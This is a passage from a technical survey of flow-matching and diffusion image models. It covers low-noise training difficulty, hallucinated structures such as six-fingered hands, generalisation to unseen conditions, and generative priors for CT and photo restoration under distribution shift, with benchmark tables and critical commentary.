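The pull that cancels errors is also difficult to learn. Zeng and Yan (2025), in *Flow Matching in the Low-Noise Regime*, explain why by comparing two noisy copies of the same image. The copies contain noise samples ε₁ and ε₂, and σ = 1 − t is the share of noise that remains. The inputs differ by σ(ε₁ − ε₂), while the target velocities differ by ε₁ − ε₂, which is 1/σ times as large. With 1% of the noise left, the network has to turn a barely visible input difference into an output difference 100 times as large. The exact field near a training image is equally steep, since the slope of (x₁ − x)/(1 − t) is also 1/σ in size. A network that fails to learn the steep part therefore loses some of its ability to pull samples back.

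Numerical analysts call such a problem *ill-conditioned*. Under assumptions about the shape of the loss near its minimum, Zeng and Yan show that the number of gradient-descent steps needed grows at least as fast as 1/σ². Cutting the noise to a tenth would then require about a hundred times as many steps. Practical training uses other optimisers and mixes all noise levels, so the result suggests that lower noise slows training but doesn't predict by how much.

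When Zeng and Yan trained a network on CIFAR-10, the loss was higher at very low noise than at moderate noise or even pure noise, and it fell most slowly there. Some of that loss is probably unavoidable on test images, because very faint noise can look just like fine texture. The network's internal features also became less useful for classification when the input was almost clean. Zeng and Yan suggest that a network has limited sensitivity to its input, and that fitting the steep velocity uses this up on noise.

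Local Contrastive Flow stops training the velocity below a chosen noise level. In that range it instead trains one of the network's inner layers so that the features of a nearly clean image match those of the same image with slightly more noise and differ from those of other images. FID improved faster and ended lower on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 64×64-pixel photographs. Dropping the low-noise velocity loss without the feature training was not enough to produce these gains.

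The gain is surprising because the loss no longer trains the velocity directly in the last stretch of the path, so the network has to extrapolate it from noisier inputs. Zeng and Yan did not disturb the samples to see whether they return to the data, so the better FID doesn't establish better error correction. They describe their experiments as a proof of concept and leave high-resolution images to later work.

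### Malformed images from familiar inputs

Steepness matters between training images as well as close to them. In the one-pixel flow, a sample just above 0 has to end at +1 and one just below 0 at −1. At t = 0.9, moving x from −0.01 to +0.01 changes the expected final value from −0.72 to +0.72. If the network's output changes more gradually, some samples will end at values in between, which appear nowhere in the data. These hallucinations can occur even when the noise and the condition are ordinary.

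In *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on data with three narrow peaks. A stronger penalty on the network's weights and a smaller training set each made the learned score smoother and put more samples between the peaks. On photographs of hands, the error in the score accounted for 44% of the variation in hallucinations, a moderate relationship. Training with a penalty on overly smooth scores cut hallucinations by up to about a quarter. Such a penalty could make the generator copy its training images, because the smoothing that allows hallucinations also allows new images. The exact field, which is very steep, only reproduces the training images.

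A hand with six fingers is the best-known example of a hallucination in a generated image. Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, link such images to their *local intrinsic dimension*, the number of independent ways in which the model could vary them. To estimate it, they add a little noise to a finished image and have the network predict that noise. The network can pick out noise that leads away from the images it has learned to produce, but not noise that turns the image into another such image. The remaining squared error is therefore roughly a count of the directions in which the model can vary the image.

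An unusually high count suggests that the model has added a direction of variation that real hands don't have, such as the number of fingers. This is a local failure of alignment, because errors in that direction move samples away from the data. A model can therefore be robust for most samples and still produce some malformed ones.

To test local intrinsic dimension, the group generated 128 images of hands with EDM, a diffusion model, and asked people to mark the malformed ones. The measure separated malformed from correct hands better than two alternatives: how much the result changes when the starting noise changes slightly, and how much the predicted image fluctuates during sampling. The measure works only at a suitably low noise level, and the reported result uses the level that performed best.

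The group then used the measure to steer sampling, a method they call Intrinsic Quenching. During a short interval near the end of sampling, the sampler moves images towards a lower local intrinsic dimension, except those whose value is already low. Annotators first looked at 128 real images to learn what was normal. They then marked structural errors in the generated images without knowing which method had produced each image. The table gives the share of images they marked as hallucinated.

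| Images | Standard sampling | Intrinsic Quenching |
|---|---|---|
| Hands | 29.3% | 9.0% |
| Human faces | 8.2% | 4.2% |
| Animal faces | 6.9% | 5.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 37.3% | 10.2% |

The confidence intervals for animal faces overlap, so that difference may be due to chance. For hands, the annotators picked the quenched version as one of the best in 68.0% of cases and the standard version in 39.8%. FID for hands got slightly worse, from 16.3 to 16.6, despite a threefold drop in malformed hands, so a score that compares feature statistics can evidently fail to reflect such an improvement.

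These results come from diffusion models. A flow's velocity can be converted into the same noise prediction, so the measure also applies to flows. The size of the benefit may differ, because the two families behaved very differently on the two moons.

The group also tried Stable Diffusion XL, a large text-to-image diffusion model, with one prompt chosen because it often produced malformed hands. Three annotators judged 64 images per method, and the share of hallucinations fell from 77.1% to 53.1%. The group could correct individual pictures by adjusting the settings but found no setting that worked for all of them. They suspect this is due to the diversity of the training data, because a sound hand in front of an intricate pattern can have the same local intrinsic dimension as a six-fingered hand against a plain wall.

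## How well do flows handle conditions they never saw?

How well a flow handles a new condition depends largely on how the images it should produce relate to its training images. For a generator trained on zeros and ones, a batch containing both requires only familiar images in new proportions. For a generator trained on a letter at 0° and 36°, the right images for 18° lie between familiar ones. For a generator trained on the digits 0 to 8, images of a 9 lie outside the training support. None of these new conditions contributes to the training loss, so the output depends on how the network generalizes from the conditions it trained on. If it generalizes smoothly, the result is much more likely to be right for the angle than for the 9.

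### New mixtures and new classes

In *A Flow Matching Algorithm for Many-Shot Adaptation to Unseen Distributions*, Ingebrand, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2026) tested flows on mixtures of classes and on new classes. On MNIST, they trained flows on the digits 0 to 8, then requested batches that mix two of these digits and batches of 9s.

Their standard conditional flow receives ten numbers, with a 1 for each requested digit and 0 elsewhere. A mixture has two 1s, which never happens in training. A 9 is harder still because the tenth number is 0 throughout training, so the loss never adjusts the weights that multiply it. A request for a 9 therefore feeds the essentially random initial values of those weights into the rest of the network.

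For an equal mixture of conditions a and b, the right velocity is a weighted average of the two separate velocities:

v(x, t) = w(x, t)·v_a(x, t) + (1 − w(x, t))·v_b(x, t)

Here w is the probability that the noisy image x belongs to a, which varies with x. Suppose a is the single-pixel image −1 and b is +1. Late in the path, w is almost 0 near x = 1, so a sample there goes to +1. A network that used w = ½ everywhere would output −x/(1 − t), which takes every sample to 0, a value that belongs to neither condition.

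A user can avoid this problem by choosing one of the two labels at random for each picture. "Mixture" here means a batch with some 3s and some 5s, not one picture that contains both, so the horse-riding astronaut is not a mixture.

The group's own method, Function Projection for Flow Matching (FP-FM), replaces the label with example images from the new distribution. Its network outputs many basis velocity fields g₁, …, g_k, and a least-squares fit to the examples finds the coefficients:

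v(x, t) ≈ Σᵢ cᵢ·gᵢ(x, t)

The *static* version uses one set of coefficients for the whole path, the *temporal* version recomputes them at each time, and the *dynamic* version recomputes them at each time and position. In the single-pixel example, if v_a and v_b are the only basis fields and the coefficients don't depend on x, as in the static and temporal versions, every combination is a straight line in x and can only turn Gaussian noise into another Gaussian, never into two separate values. A larger basis loosens this limit but doesn't remove it.

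Ingebrand and colleagues compared FP-FM with several alternatives. Classifier guidance trains a classifier to recognise the target images and follows its gradient during sampling. Distribution guidance trains a second flow to choose the starting noise for the first. Fine-tuning continues training on the examples. The table gives FID and the *precision* on the unseen digit. Precision is the share of generated images that fall among the real ones in feature space.

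| Model | Receives | FID, familiar digits | FID, mixtures | FID, unseen digit | Precision, unseen digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional flow | Nothing | 97.9 | 88.6 | 92.8 | 0.30 |
| Conditional flow | Label | 12.5 | 23.2 | 31.9 | 0.31 |
| Classifier guidance | Examples | 82.0 | 80.2 | 89.0 | 0.44 |
| Distribution guidance | Examples | 18.4 | 22.0 | 15.7 | 0.69 |
| Fine-tuning | Examples | 80.3 | 81.4 | 81.5 | 0.74 |
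| FP-FM, static | Examples | 16.7 | 21.0 | 22.5 | 0.55 |
| FP-FM, temporal | Examples | 14.1 | 17.5 | 17.7 | 0.57 |
| FP-FM, dynamic | Examples | 17.4 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 0.72 |
| Real images | – | 11.2 | 12.9 | 10.3 | 0.90 |

The FIDs of around 80 and above are probably misleading. Each is an average over five runs with a standard deviation larger than the average, which is almost exactly what one failed run and four ordinary ones would produce. Classifier guidance and fine-tuning both start from the unconditional flow, so one failed training run could have raised the FIDs in all three rows. Without that run, the FIDs on the unseen digit would be about 25 for the unconditional flow, 20 for classifier guidance and 12 for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning would then be the best method on the unseen digit, and both fine-tuning and classifier guidance would slightly beat FP-FM on mixtures.

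The conditional flow is the only model in the table that has to extrapolate from a label. It lost some quality on mixtures and most of its precision on the 9. The unconditional flow, which does not use the label, has about the same precision on the 9 (0.38 without the apparent failed run), so requesting a 9 by its label worked no better than generating without one. Some of the successes were presumably 4s and 7s that look like 9s.

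Distribution guidance can only produce images that the original flow can make, so Ingebrand and colleagues expected it to do worse on the 9 than it did. It probably did better because a flow is reversible. Running the flow backwards from a picture of a 9 gives some starting noise, and running it forwards from that noise returns the 9. Ordinary sampling may almost never draw such noise, but a second flow can learn to produce it. Distribution guidance did poorly in a two-dimensional test, reaching a precision of only 0.016 when the flow had trained on arcs and the target was a spiral.

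*Transflow Learning* (Gambardella, Baydin and Torr, 2019), an older method, used the same reversibility without further training. It ran example images backwards through a normalising flow trained on celebrity faces to recover their starting noise, then drew new noise from a Gaussian between the average of that noise and the original noise distribution. Five pictures of red-haired people were enough to generate red-haired faces, and paintings and cartoon faces also gave recognisable results. Examples that could not be interpreted as faces often produced nonsense.

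It was hard to tell by looking at a photograph whether the flow could handle it as a condition. Given photographs of Barack Obama with a solid block of colour over the eyes, the flow generated men with a neon-green bar across the face, although the training set had no such images. When the block consisted of random pixels, the outputs were no longer faces. The flow assigned a slightly higher likelihood to the photograph with the solid block than to the untouched photograph, and a far lower likelihood to the one with random pixels.

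Ingebrand and colleagues also tested new classes on ImageNet, training on 900 classes and holding out 100. In this test, they left out mixtures and the unconditional and guided models. For each new class, the adapted models received 128 photographs, and fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

| Model | FID, familiar classes | FID, unseen classes | Precision, familiar classes | Precision, unseen classes |
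|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional flow | 154.1 | 382.2 | 0.478 | 0.011 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 150.7 | 222.4 | 0.487 | 0.264 |
| FP-FM, static | 348.1 | 339.8 | 0.023 | 0.018 |
| FP-FM, temporal | 207.6 | 212.8 | 0.289 | 0.252 |
| FP-FM, dynamic | 136.6 | 130.2 | 0.412 | 0.433 |
| Real images | 75.8 | 76.4 | 0.696 | 0.693 |

These FIDs compare only 128 generated images with 128 real ones per class, which is why even real photographs score about 76. Each model was also trained only once. Even so, the conditional flow's collapse is far too large to be noise. The scores don't distinguish convincing pictures of the wrong thing from visibly broken ones, so they don't show how much of this failure was silent.

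Dynamic FP-FM did as well on unseen classes as on familiar ones, but partly by reusing the example images. It computes the exact velocity field for these images, which would only copy them if used alone, and projects that field onto the basis. Each channel of the image code has 1,024 numbers and the basis has 512 fields, so the projection can preserve the copying field in up to half of all directions.

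Ingebrand and colleagues report that the ImageNet outputs largely reconstruct the examples with minor changes. Their nearest-neighbour check suggests less copying. Generated images were about as far from the examples as new photographs were, and 7.5% were unusually close, compared with the 5% that would be normal. They still recommend the temporal version for images. On unseen classes, it performed about as well as fine-tuning and took about a thirtieth of the time.

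### Conditions between known ones

An angle or a drug's chemical structure places similar conditions close together, so a smooth network can interpolate between them, whereas a ten-number digit label contains no information about which digits look alike. *Shortest-Path Flow Matching with Mixture-Conditioned Bases for OOD Generalization to Unseen Conditions* (Rubbi, Akbarnejad and colleagues, 2026) introduces SP-FM, which uses the similarity between conditions to choose where the flow starts.

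Instead of using the same Gaussian noise for every condition, SP-FM draws the starting point from a mixture of Gaussians that depends on c:

x₀ ~ Σᵢ pᵢ(c) · N( θᵢ(c), σ²I )

Small networks predict the centres θᵢ and weights pᵢ of the Gaussians. Each training round draws starting points and training images for one condition and pairs nearby ones, as in optimal-transport flow matching. It then either trains the velocity on the straight lines between the pairs or moves the Gaussians to shorten those lines. After training, the starting distribution is a rough version of the target, and the flow only has to correct the remaining difference.

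Suppose the condition is a number c, the image is a single pixel with a value near 10c, and training covers c = 0, 1 and 2. For c = 1.5, a standard flow has to move its samples about 15 units from the usual noise. SP-FM can start them near 15 if its small network interpolates well, so errors in the velocity act over a shorter distance.

For c = 5, the starting point depends on how the small network extrapolates. If its output levels off at 20, a flow that has learned only small corrections probably won't cover the remaining 30 units. The uncertainty is now in the starting distribution instead of the velocity, and the loss doesn't determine that for unseen conditions either.

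An ordinary conditional flow also shares one network across conditions and can benefit from its smoothness, so Rubbi and colleagues overstate the effect of a fixed starting distribution when they argue that it makes each condition an independent problem. Their theory describes the target as a Gaussian mixture with J fixed centres in D dimensions. With I Gaussians in the starting distribution, the flow has J − I·D unknowns left, so each added Gaussian removes D of them. They assume that the predicted starting distribution is correct for the new condition, which is uncertain under a shift.

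The SP-FM paper tests interpolation directly with rotated letters. It uses letters drawn at 20 evenly spaced angles, with every second angle for training and the rest for testing, so each test angle is less than 20° from a training angle. SP-FM's Wasserstein distance to the correct shape was 0.532 for the letter W and 0.543 for Y, compared with 0.618 and 0.628 for a standard conditional flow. For W, SP-FM's starting distribution was already at 0.610, about as close as the standard flow's finished output.

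In this test, the Gaussians' centres did not depend on the condition. Each centre started at a sample from one training condition, and the network predicted only the Gaussians' weights. The starting distribution for a new angle was therefore a blend of those learned for known angles, so the method interpolated by design.

The gains were much larger on two datasets of microscopy images. BBBC021 shows breast cancer cells treated with drugs, and RxRx1 shows cells in which short RNA molecules suppress particular genes. The flow had to predict how cells look after a treatment absent from training.

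| Dataset | Training treatments | Test treatments | Wasserstein distance, standard flow | Wasserstein distance, SP-FM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBBC021 | 25 | 9 | 108.4 | 29.5 |
| RxRx1 | 853 | 213 | 118.7 | 30.9 |

Both flows generated lists of 768 features rather than images. The features come from DINOv2, an image-recognition network, and the distances compare them. The gains therefore don't show that SP-FM would generate convincing or correct images of cells.

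SP-FM's gains may not come mainly from better extrapolation either. In a separate test, the standard flow's error grew more than tenfold as the data went from 50 to 500 dimensions, while SP-FM's stayed stable. The standard flow may therefore have fitted the 768 features poorly even for treatments it had seen. Starting near typical treated cells would also help with almost any new treatment, even if the model had not predicted that treatment's specific effect. On four single-cell gene-expression datasets, SP-FM reduced the same distance by at most 1.4%.

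### Unfamiliar images as the starting point

Some flows start from a real image instead of noise. *Uncertainty-Aware Distribution-to-Distribution Flow Matching for Scientific Imaging* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies flows that turn images of untreated cells into images of cells after a given treatment. The source image, the treatment, or both can be unfamiliar, and an unfamiliar source image puts the sampler in an unfamiliar state from the first step.

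Their stochastic flow adds fresh noise while sampling and corrects for it with a learned score, as diffusion samplers can. The usual equation is

dx = ( v + ½σ²·s ) dt + σ dW

where σ sets the amount of noise and dW is the random increment. The term with the score s offsets the spreading that the noise causes. Wu and colleagues print a minus sign before this term, which would double the spreading instead of cancelling it. If the sign is not a misprint, their sampler does not preserve the distribution as they intend.

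During training, the software also adds noise to the blends of source and target images, most of it near the middle of the path, so the network learns from a wider range of states. Wu and colleagues credit the better results to the combination of training noise and random sampling, but their comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two.

The tests used BBBC021 and JUMP, a second collection of cell images. One shift artificially changed the image intensity to imitate differences between laboratories. Another added new drugs to this change. The others were a cell line absent from training and new assay plates, the trays that hold the samples. The table gives FID for each shift, in the group's own order of severity. SDEdit is a simpler method that adds some noise to the source image and then removes it.

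| Shift | Severity | Deterministic flow | Stochastic flow | SDEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs and changed intensity (BBBC021) | Extreme | 103.7 | 33.3 | 37.2 |
| Changed intensity (BBBC021) | High | 62.0 | 28.1 | 29.6 |
| New cell line (JUMP) | Medium | 39.1 | 25.1 | 34.0 |
| New plates (JUMP) | Low | 17.8 | 18.0 | 13.2 |

The stochastic and deterministic flows performed almost equally on new plates, the mildest shift. The stochastic flow's advantage over the deterministic one was greatest on BBBC021, but SDEdit came close to it there. Noise hides part of an unfamiliar source image, including some of its unusual intensity, and this alone may explain much of the improvement on BBBC021. The new cell line is better evidence for the stochastic flow, which clearly beat both SDEdit and the deterministic flow there.

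Each FID covers 5,000 images from a whole scenario, so a flow could score well by producing generally plausible treated cells while getting the effect of one drug wrong. The new-drug scenario also includes the intensity change, so it doesn't show how the flows would handle a new drug in otherwise familiar images.

Wu and colleagues then tested whether uncertainty could identify unreliable outputs. They created four versions of the network by randomly switching off some of its units, and ran each version four times on the same input. The variation between the versions' average outputs estimates *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from limited training data. The variation between runs of one version estimates *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from the randomness of the transformation. To get better estimates from so few runs, they used each noise sequence twice, the second time with its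 sign reversed.

Wu and colleagues used low uncertainty, rather than high, as the warning sign of a bad output, because they found that outputs could become too similar to one another under a shift. A user who took agreement between samples as a sign of reliability could therefore trust bad images. The table gives the AUROC of both scores. The filtered columns compare familiar inputs whose outputs had clearly low error with unfamiliar inputs whose outputs had clearly high error. The unfiltered columns include every case.

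| Shift | Epistemic, filtered | Aleatoric, filtered | Epistemic, unfiltered | Aleatoric, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs and changed intensity (BBBC021) | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Changed intensity (BBBC021) | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| New cell line (JUMP) | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Changed intensity (JUMP) | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| New plates (JUMP) | – | – | 0.54 | 0.52 |

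The filtered results are useful, but they make the scores look better than they are because they leave out borderline outputs, where a user most needs a warning. On new plates the scores were close to guessing, but this matters little because nearly all of those outputs were reliable. The aleatoric score for changed intensity on JUMP is more worrying. It was well below 0.5, which means that the unfamiliar images mostly had higher uncertainty than the familiar ones, so the warning ran in the wrong direction. The same kind of change on BBBC021 had the opposite effect, so without examples of the shift, a user would not know whether to treat high or low uncertainty as a warning. Wu and colleagues advise checking the direction again in other settings.

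### Better interpolation or a wider safe range?

Most of these gains come from better interpolation. Rubbi and colleagues assume that unseen conditions come from the same overall distribution as the training conditions, and they tested SP-FM on treatments held out from existing collections. Good results on these treatments support using SP-FM for similar drugs, but not for a drug with a new mechanism, whose effect on cells may be unlike anything in the training set.

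Fine-tuning and FP-FM can generate images outside the original support, but they need dozens of examples from the new condition, which means it is no longer unseen. They are practical for someone who has 70 pictures of the missing digit, but they don't help when only a label or a prompt is available.

The stochastic flow has the strongest evidence of a wider range, because it improved results on a changed intensity and a new cell line without any examples of either. The limits of that range are still unknown. The four levels of severity combine different datasets and kinds of shift, so they don't show how quickly errors grow as a single condition moves away from the training data. Any bound on the error under an unseen condition also requires an assumption about how quickly the correct images change with the condition. Training a flow to flag unfamiliar conditions could help users avoid conditions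 it can't handle, but it wouldn't widen the flow's range.

The models in these tests were conditioned on class labels, angles or treatments, not free text. A text encoder gives related prompts similar codes, so a large text-to-image generator probably has more to interpolate from than a flow given a label for the digit 9 that was absent from its training. The example-based methods suggest that reference pictures may help when a prompt calls for images unlike anything in the training data, but the experiments give no reason to expect a reliable result from the prompt alone.

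## What happens when a flow restores images unlike its training images?

A flow that restores an image has more information than one that follows a prompt, because it also receives a measurement of that image. A flow trained on a different kind of image can still give a good result if the measurement determines what the image contains. Otherwise, the flow fills in the missing content with structure from its training images.

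### What a measurement leaves open

The standard form of the problem is

y = Ax + noise

Here x is the unknown image and y is the measurement. The *forward operator* A describes what the instrument does to an image. For a blurred photograph, A is the blur. For a computed tomography (CT) scanner, A adds up the object's density along each X-ray, from many angles.

Suppose an image has two pixels and the instrument measures only their sum. A reading of 1.0 fits (0.5, 0.5), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) equally well, because raising one pixel and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change the sum. Changes that leave the measurement the same make up the *null space* of A. The measurement contains no information about that part of the image, so a reconstruction method has to get it from another source.

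When several images x fit the same measurement y, a generative prior uses a trained generator to choose among them. By Bayes' rule, p(x | y) is proportional to p(y | x)·p(x). The first factor is higher for images that fit the measurement, and the second is higher for images that the generator is likely to produce. Suppose an image has two pixels and the measurement is their sum. If the training images all resemble (0.8, 0.2), the method will return (0.8, 0.2) for a reading of 1.0. If the true image is (0.2, 0.8), that answer is wrong even though it fits the measurement perfectly.

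Denker, Hertrich and Neumayer (2026), in *A Stability Benchmark of Generative Regularizers for Inverse Problems*, sort restoration problems by how much the measurement leaves open:

- *Ill-conditioned* problems have no null space, but the instrument records some patterns so faintly that noise swamps them. Examples are deblurring and low-dose CT from all angles.
- *Identifiable* problems have a null space, but only one realistic image fits the measurement. Examples are a photograph with randomly missing pixels and CT from fewer angles.
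- *Non-identifiable* problems have several realistic solutions. Examples are a photograph with a large block missing and extreme enlargement.

This classification depends on knowing which images are realistic. Under a distribution shift, the true image may lie outside the generator's range of realistic images, so a wrong answer can look unique even when the problem is identifiable.

### The PnP-Flow loop

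PnP-Flow, which Martin and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a flow-matching model as the prior. It is called plug-and-play (PnP) because the flow trains only on images, so the same network works for deblurring, enlargement or CT. Rearranging the velocity formula from the one-pixel example gives the expected final value, m = x + (1 − t)·v(x, t), so a single call to the network turns a noisy image into an estimate of the clean one.

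The software starts from a rough image and repeats three operations while t rises from 0 to 1:

1. *Enforce data consistency.* Move the current image x towards agreement with the measurement, which gives z.
2. *Add noise.* Mix z with fresh Gaussian noise ε in the same proportions as in training: z̃ = (1 − t)·ε + t·z.
3. *Denoise.* Replace the image with z̃ + (1 − t)·v(z̃, t).

Denker and colleagues run 100 rounds, and in each round they average the denoised image over five noise draws. The early rounds determine the broad layout and the later rounds determine the detail, as in ordinary sampling.

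The original data step is z = x − γ·Aᵀ(Ax − y), where γ sets how strongly the measurement counts. Denker and colleagues found it unstable at low noise, where γ has to be large. They instead choose the z that minimises

½‖z − x‖² + (γ/2)‖Az − y‖²

For a single pixel, A is a number a. The original step multiplies the pixel's distance from the value that fits the measurement by 1 − γa², so the distance grows once γa² exceeds 2. The replacement step divides the distance by 1 + γa², so it can't overshoot.

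Neither version changes the null-space component of the image. In the two-pixel example, the data step raises or lowers both pixels by the same amount, so the measurement determines their sum and the flow determines their difference. Adding noise doesn't remove the problem of unfamiliar inputs either. The mixture z̃ resembles a training state only if z resembles a training image or the noise is strong enough to hide z. In the late rounds, the noise is too weak to hide an unfamiliar image, so the network receives inputs for which the training loss did not constrain its output.

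### Walnut scans and the wrong training images

The benchmark's main test compares PnP-Flow with several diffusion methods at reconstructing slices of walnuts from simulated CT measurements with a little noise. DPS nudges each sampling step towards the measurement. RED-diff adjusts an image until it fits the measurement and the diffusion model can denoise it well. DiffPIR, much like PnP-Flow, repeatedly denoises the image, moves it closer to fitting the measurement and adds fresh noise.

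The other methods minimise an explicit sum, ½‖Ax − y‖² + λR(x), where R is a penalty on unlikely images. Total variation (TV), which involves no learning, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours flat areas with sharp edges. WCRR uses a small learned penalty. LSR penalises an image according to how much a denoising network would change it.

PnP-Flow did well when trained on other walnuts. With 128 angles, it reached a PSNR of 33.11 decibels and an LPIPS of 0.018, while TV reached 28.51 decibels. As the noise fell to zero, PnP-Flow's PSNR rose to 45.37, close to LSR's 45.76 and above TV's 42.61. A matching flow prior therefore did not prevent accurate reconstruction from low-noise data. DPS also trained on walnuts but stayed near 27 decibels at every noise level, probably because of its data step.

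Denker and colleagues then retrained the models on human CT scans, synthetic pictures of ellipses, or photographs of celebrity faces. The table gives the PSNR for walnut scans with 128 angles.

| Method | Trained on human CT | Trained on ellipses | Trained on faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| PnP-Flow | 25.51 | 26.33 | 26.65 |
| DPS | 21.63 | 25.50 | 24.58 |
| RED-diff | 25.08 | 26.07 | 27.93 |
| DiffPIR | 24.85 | 27.11 | 29.20 |
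| LSR | 29.48 | 26.53 | 30.16 |
| WCRR | 29.66 | 29.04 | 29.01 |
| TV (no training) | 28.51 | 28.51 | 28.51 |

PnP-Flow, DPS and RED-diff scored below TV with every substitute training set. WCRR was the only learned method that beat TV on PSNR every time. PnP-Flow's PSNR was 6.5 to 7.6 decibels lower than with walnut training, so its squared error was four to six times as large. Its LPIPS rose from 0.018 with walnuts to 0.358 with human CT, 0.138 with ellipses and 0.311 with faces.

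All four generative methods did worst when trained on human CT scans, even though those scans come from the same kind of instrument as the walnut scans. A laboratory with no walnut scans might well have chosen human scans first. Using the same kind of instrument is evidently a poor guide to whether a training set will transfer.

The restored images also showed recognisable traces of the training images. Models trained on ellipses produced flat patches, and models trained on faces smoothed the walnut's detail. In a separate test with 32 angles, Denker and colleagues increased the weight of priors trained on ellipses. When the weight was high enough, the generative methods returned ellipse-like pictures, and only DiffPIR kept some of the walnut's structure.

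A score below TV does not by itself indicate a distribution shift. DPS was already behind TV when it trained on walnuts, reaching only 27.61 decibels. *DM4CT* (Shi, Pelt and Batenburg, 2026) compared ten diffusion methods with seven others on medical, industrial and rock scans, using training and test images of the same kind of object. The table shows results for real rock scans made at a synchrotron, a powerful X-ray source.

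| Method | 200 projections | 100 projections | 60 projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV | 28.13 | 28.01 | 27.92 |
| DPS | 27.52 | 16.47 | 19.50 |
| SwinIR | 33.75 | 33.05 | 32.41 |

SwinIR is a supervised network, so its lead shows that learning can help a great deal on these scans. DPS did better with 60 projections than with 100, so its collapse at 100 is probably due to unstable settings. On simulated medical scans with 80 angles and stronger noise, DPS scored 27.81, against 25.39 for the better of two TV methods. How a method ranks against TV therefore depends heavily on the data and the solver. PnP-Flow's loss on walnuts is better evidence of a shift, because that comparison uses the same method with different training images.

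### False structure that fits the measurement

Denker and colleagues score data consistency as

‖Ax̂ − y‖² / E‖Ax − y‖²

where x̂ is the reconstruction and x the true image. A value near 1 means that the reconstruction fits the measurement about as well as the true image would, and a value far above 1 is a warning.

With 128 angles, PnP-Flow fit the measurements about equally well after training on walnuts (0.932) and on human CT (0.933), although the second model's squared image error was almost six times as large. With so many angles, this error need not lie mainly in the null space, because CT also records some patterns very faintly. If a false pattern changes each reading by 0.001 and the noise is 0.01, it is hard to detect in the measurements even if it is obvious in the image.

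A reconstruction can fit the measurements more closely and still be a worse image. With 32 angles, DiffPIR trained on walnuts reached a PSNR of 30.90 decibels and a consistency score of 0.795. When trained on human CT, it reached only 21.44 decibels, with a score of 0.353. A score that low means the reconstruction has copied some of the measurement noise. Denker and colleagues tuned each method for PSNR on validation images, which may have put more weight on the measurements because the prior was unhelpful.

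Hallucinations can appear without any distribution shift. With only 8 or 16 angles, generative methods trained on walnuts produced sharp internal structures unrelated to those in the real nut. PnP-Flow's reconstructions still fitted the data, with a consistency score of 0.715 at 16 angles. The learned penalties blurred the same regions. LSR had a smaller pixel error there than PnP-Flow, at 29.60 decibels against 27.56, but their LPIPS scores were almost equal. The measures also conflict in other comparisons.

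For a scientist or a doctor, blur is usually the safer error because it is visible. A radiologist who sees a smear where a blood vessel should be knows that the scan has not resolved that spot and can order another, but has no such reason to doubt a sharp vessel in the wrong place. A model may also miss real features. Denker and colleagues summarise InverseBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zheng and colleagues for problems in the physical sciences, as finding that diffusion priors were strongly biased towards their training distribution and often failed to recover unexpected features. This matters in medicine, where doctors may order a scan to look for such features.

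When a large block is missing from a face, learned penalties leave a smooth, unrealistic patch, while DPS and DiffPIR can fill in a coherent face. Someone repairing a holiday photograph may prefer the invented face to the blur. But when DiffPIR trained on human faces was given a picture of a cat with a block missing, it put a human face in the gap. Comparing the result with the measurement can't reveal this mistake, because the measurement includes no pixels from inside the gap.

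A strong prior can also help when the error is in the description of the instrument. Denker and colleagues tested walnut-trained models on scans whose true angles differed from the assumed ones by up to 0.7 degrees. With 128 angles, PnP-Flow reached 31.90 decibels and LSR reached 31.47. With the wrong noise model, they reached 32.31 and 32.03. The differences are small, but they suggest that a flow trained on similar objects can compensate for some errors in A. The same strong prior is a disadvantage when the object is unlike the training images.

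### Photographs and Stable Diffusion 3

The losses were much smaller on photographs. Denker and colleagues took models trained on celebrity faces and tested them on faces and animals. Animal pictures are harder for any method to restore, so a fair estimate of the shift's effect requires comparison with a model that did not specialise in faces, here PnP-LSR, a version of LSR trained on general photographs. The table gives PSNR.

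| Task | PnP-Flow, faces | PnP-Flow, animals | PnP-LSR, faces | PnP-LSR, animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deblurring | 32.00 | 27.72 | 31.43 | 27.80 |
| Randomly missing pixels | 34.15 | 29.71 | 34.23 | 30.67 |
| Enlargement, 2× | 30.59 | 26.71 | 29.92 | 26.66 |
| Enlargement, 4× | 27.01 | 23.92 | 25.99 | 23.92 |

PnP-Flow lost 3.1 to 4.4 decibels when it moved to animal images. PnP-LSR lost 2.1 to 3.6, although animals were not obviously less similar to its training images. By that comparison, the unfamiliar subject accounted for only about 0.6 to 1 decibel of PnP-Flow's loss, and the rest came from the pictures being harder to restore in general. PnP-Flow no longer outperformed PnP-LSR, but its performance did not collapse as it had on the walnuts.

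Face-trained PnP-Flow handled cats better than walnuts, possibly because the network had learned textures and edges that many photographs share. But the photographic tests also used different measurements, so the subject was not the only difference.

Denker and colleagues also tried a large text-to-image flow, Stable Diffusion 3.0, on the walnuts. They used Flow-DPS, which guides the flow towards the measurement during sampling, with the prompt "a computed tomography image of a walnut". The method's original three correction steps per sampling step were not enough for CT, so they allowed up to 50.

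| Model | PSNR, 32 angles | PSNR, 128 angles | LPIPS, 32 angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 26.78 | 27.78 | 0.098 |
| DiffPIR trained on faces | 27.57 | 29.20 | 0.067 |
| DiffPIR trained on ellipses | 24.70 | 27.11 | 0.228 |
| DiffPIR trained on human CT | 21.44 | 24.85 | 0.537 |

The large model did not match DiffPIR trained on walnuts or even on faces. It beat the models trained on ellipses and human CT, as well as PnP-Flow with any of the substitute training sets. Its reconstructions were too smooth.

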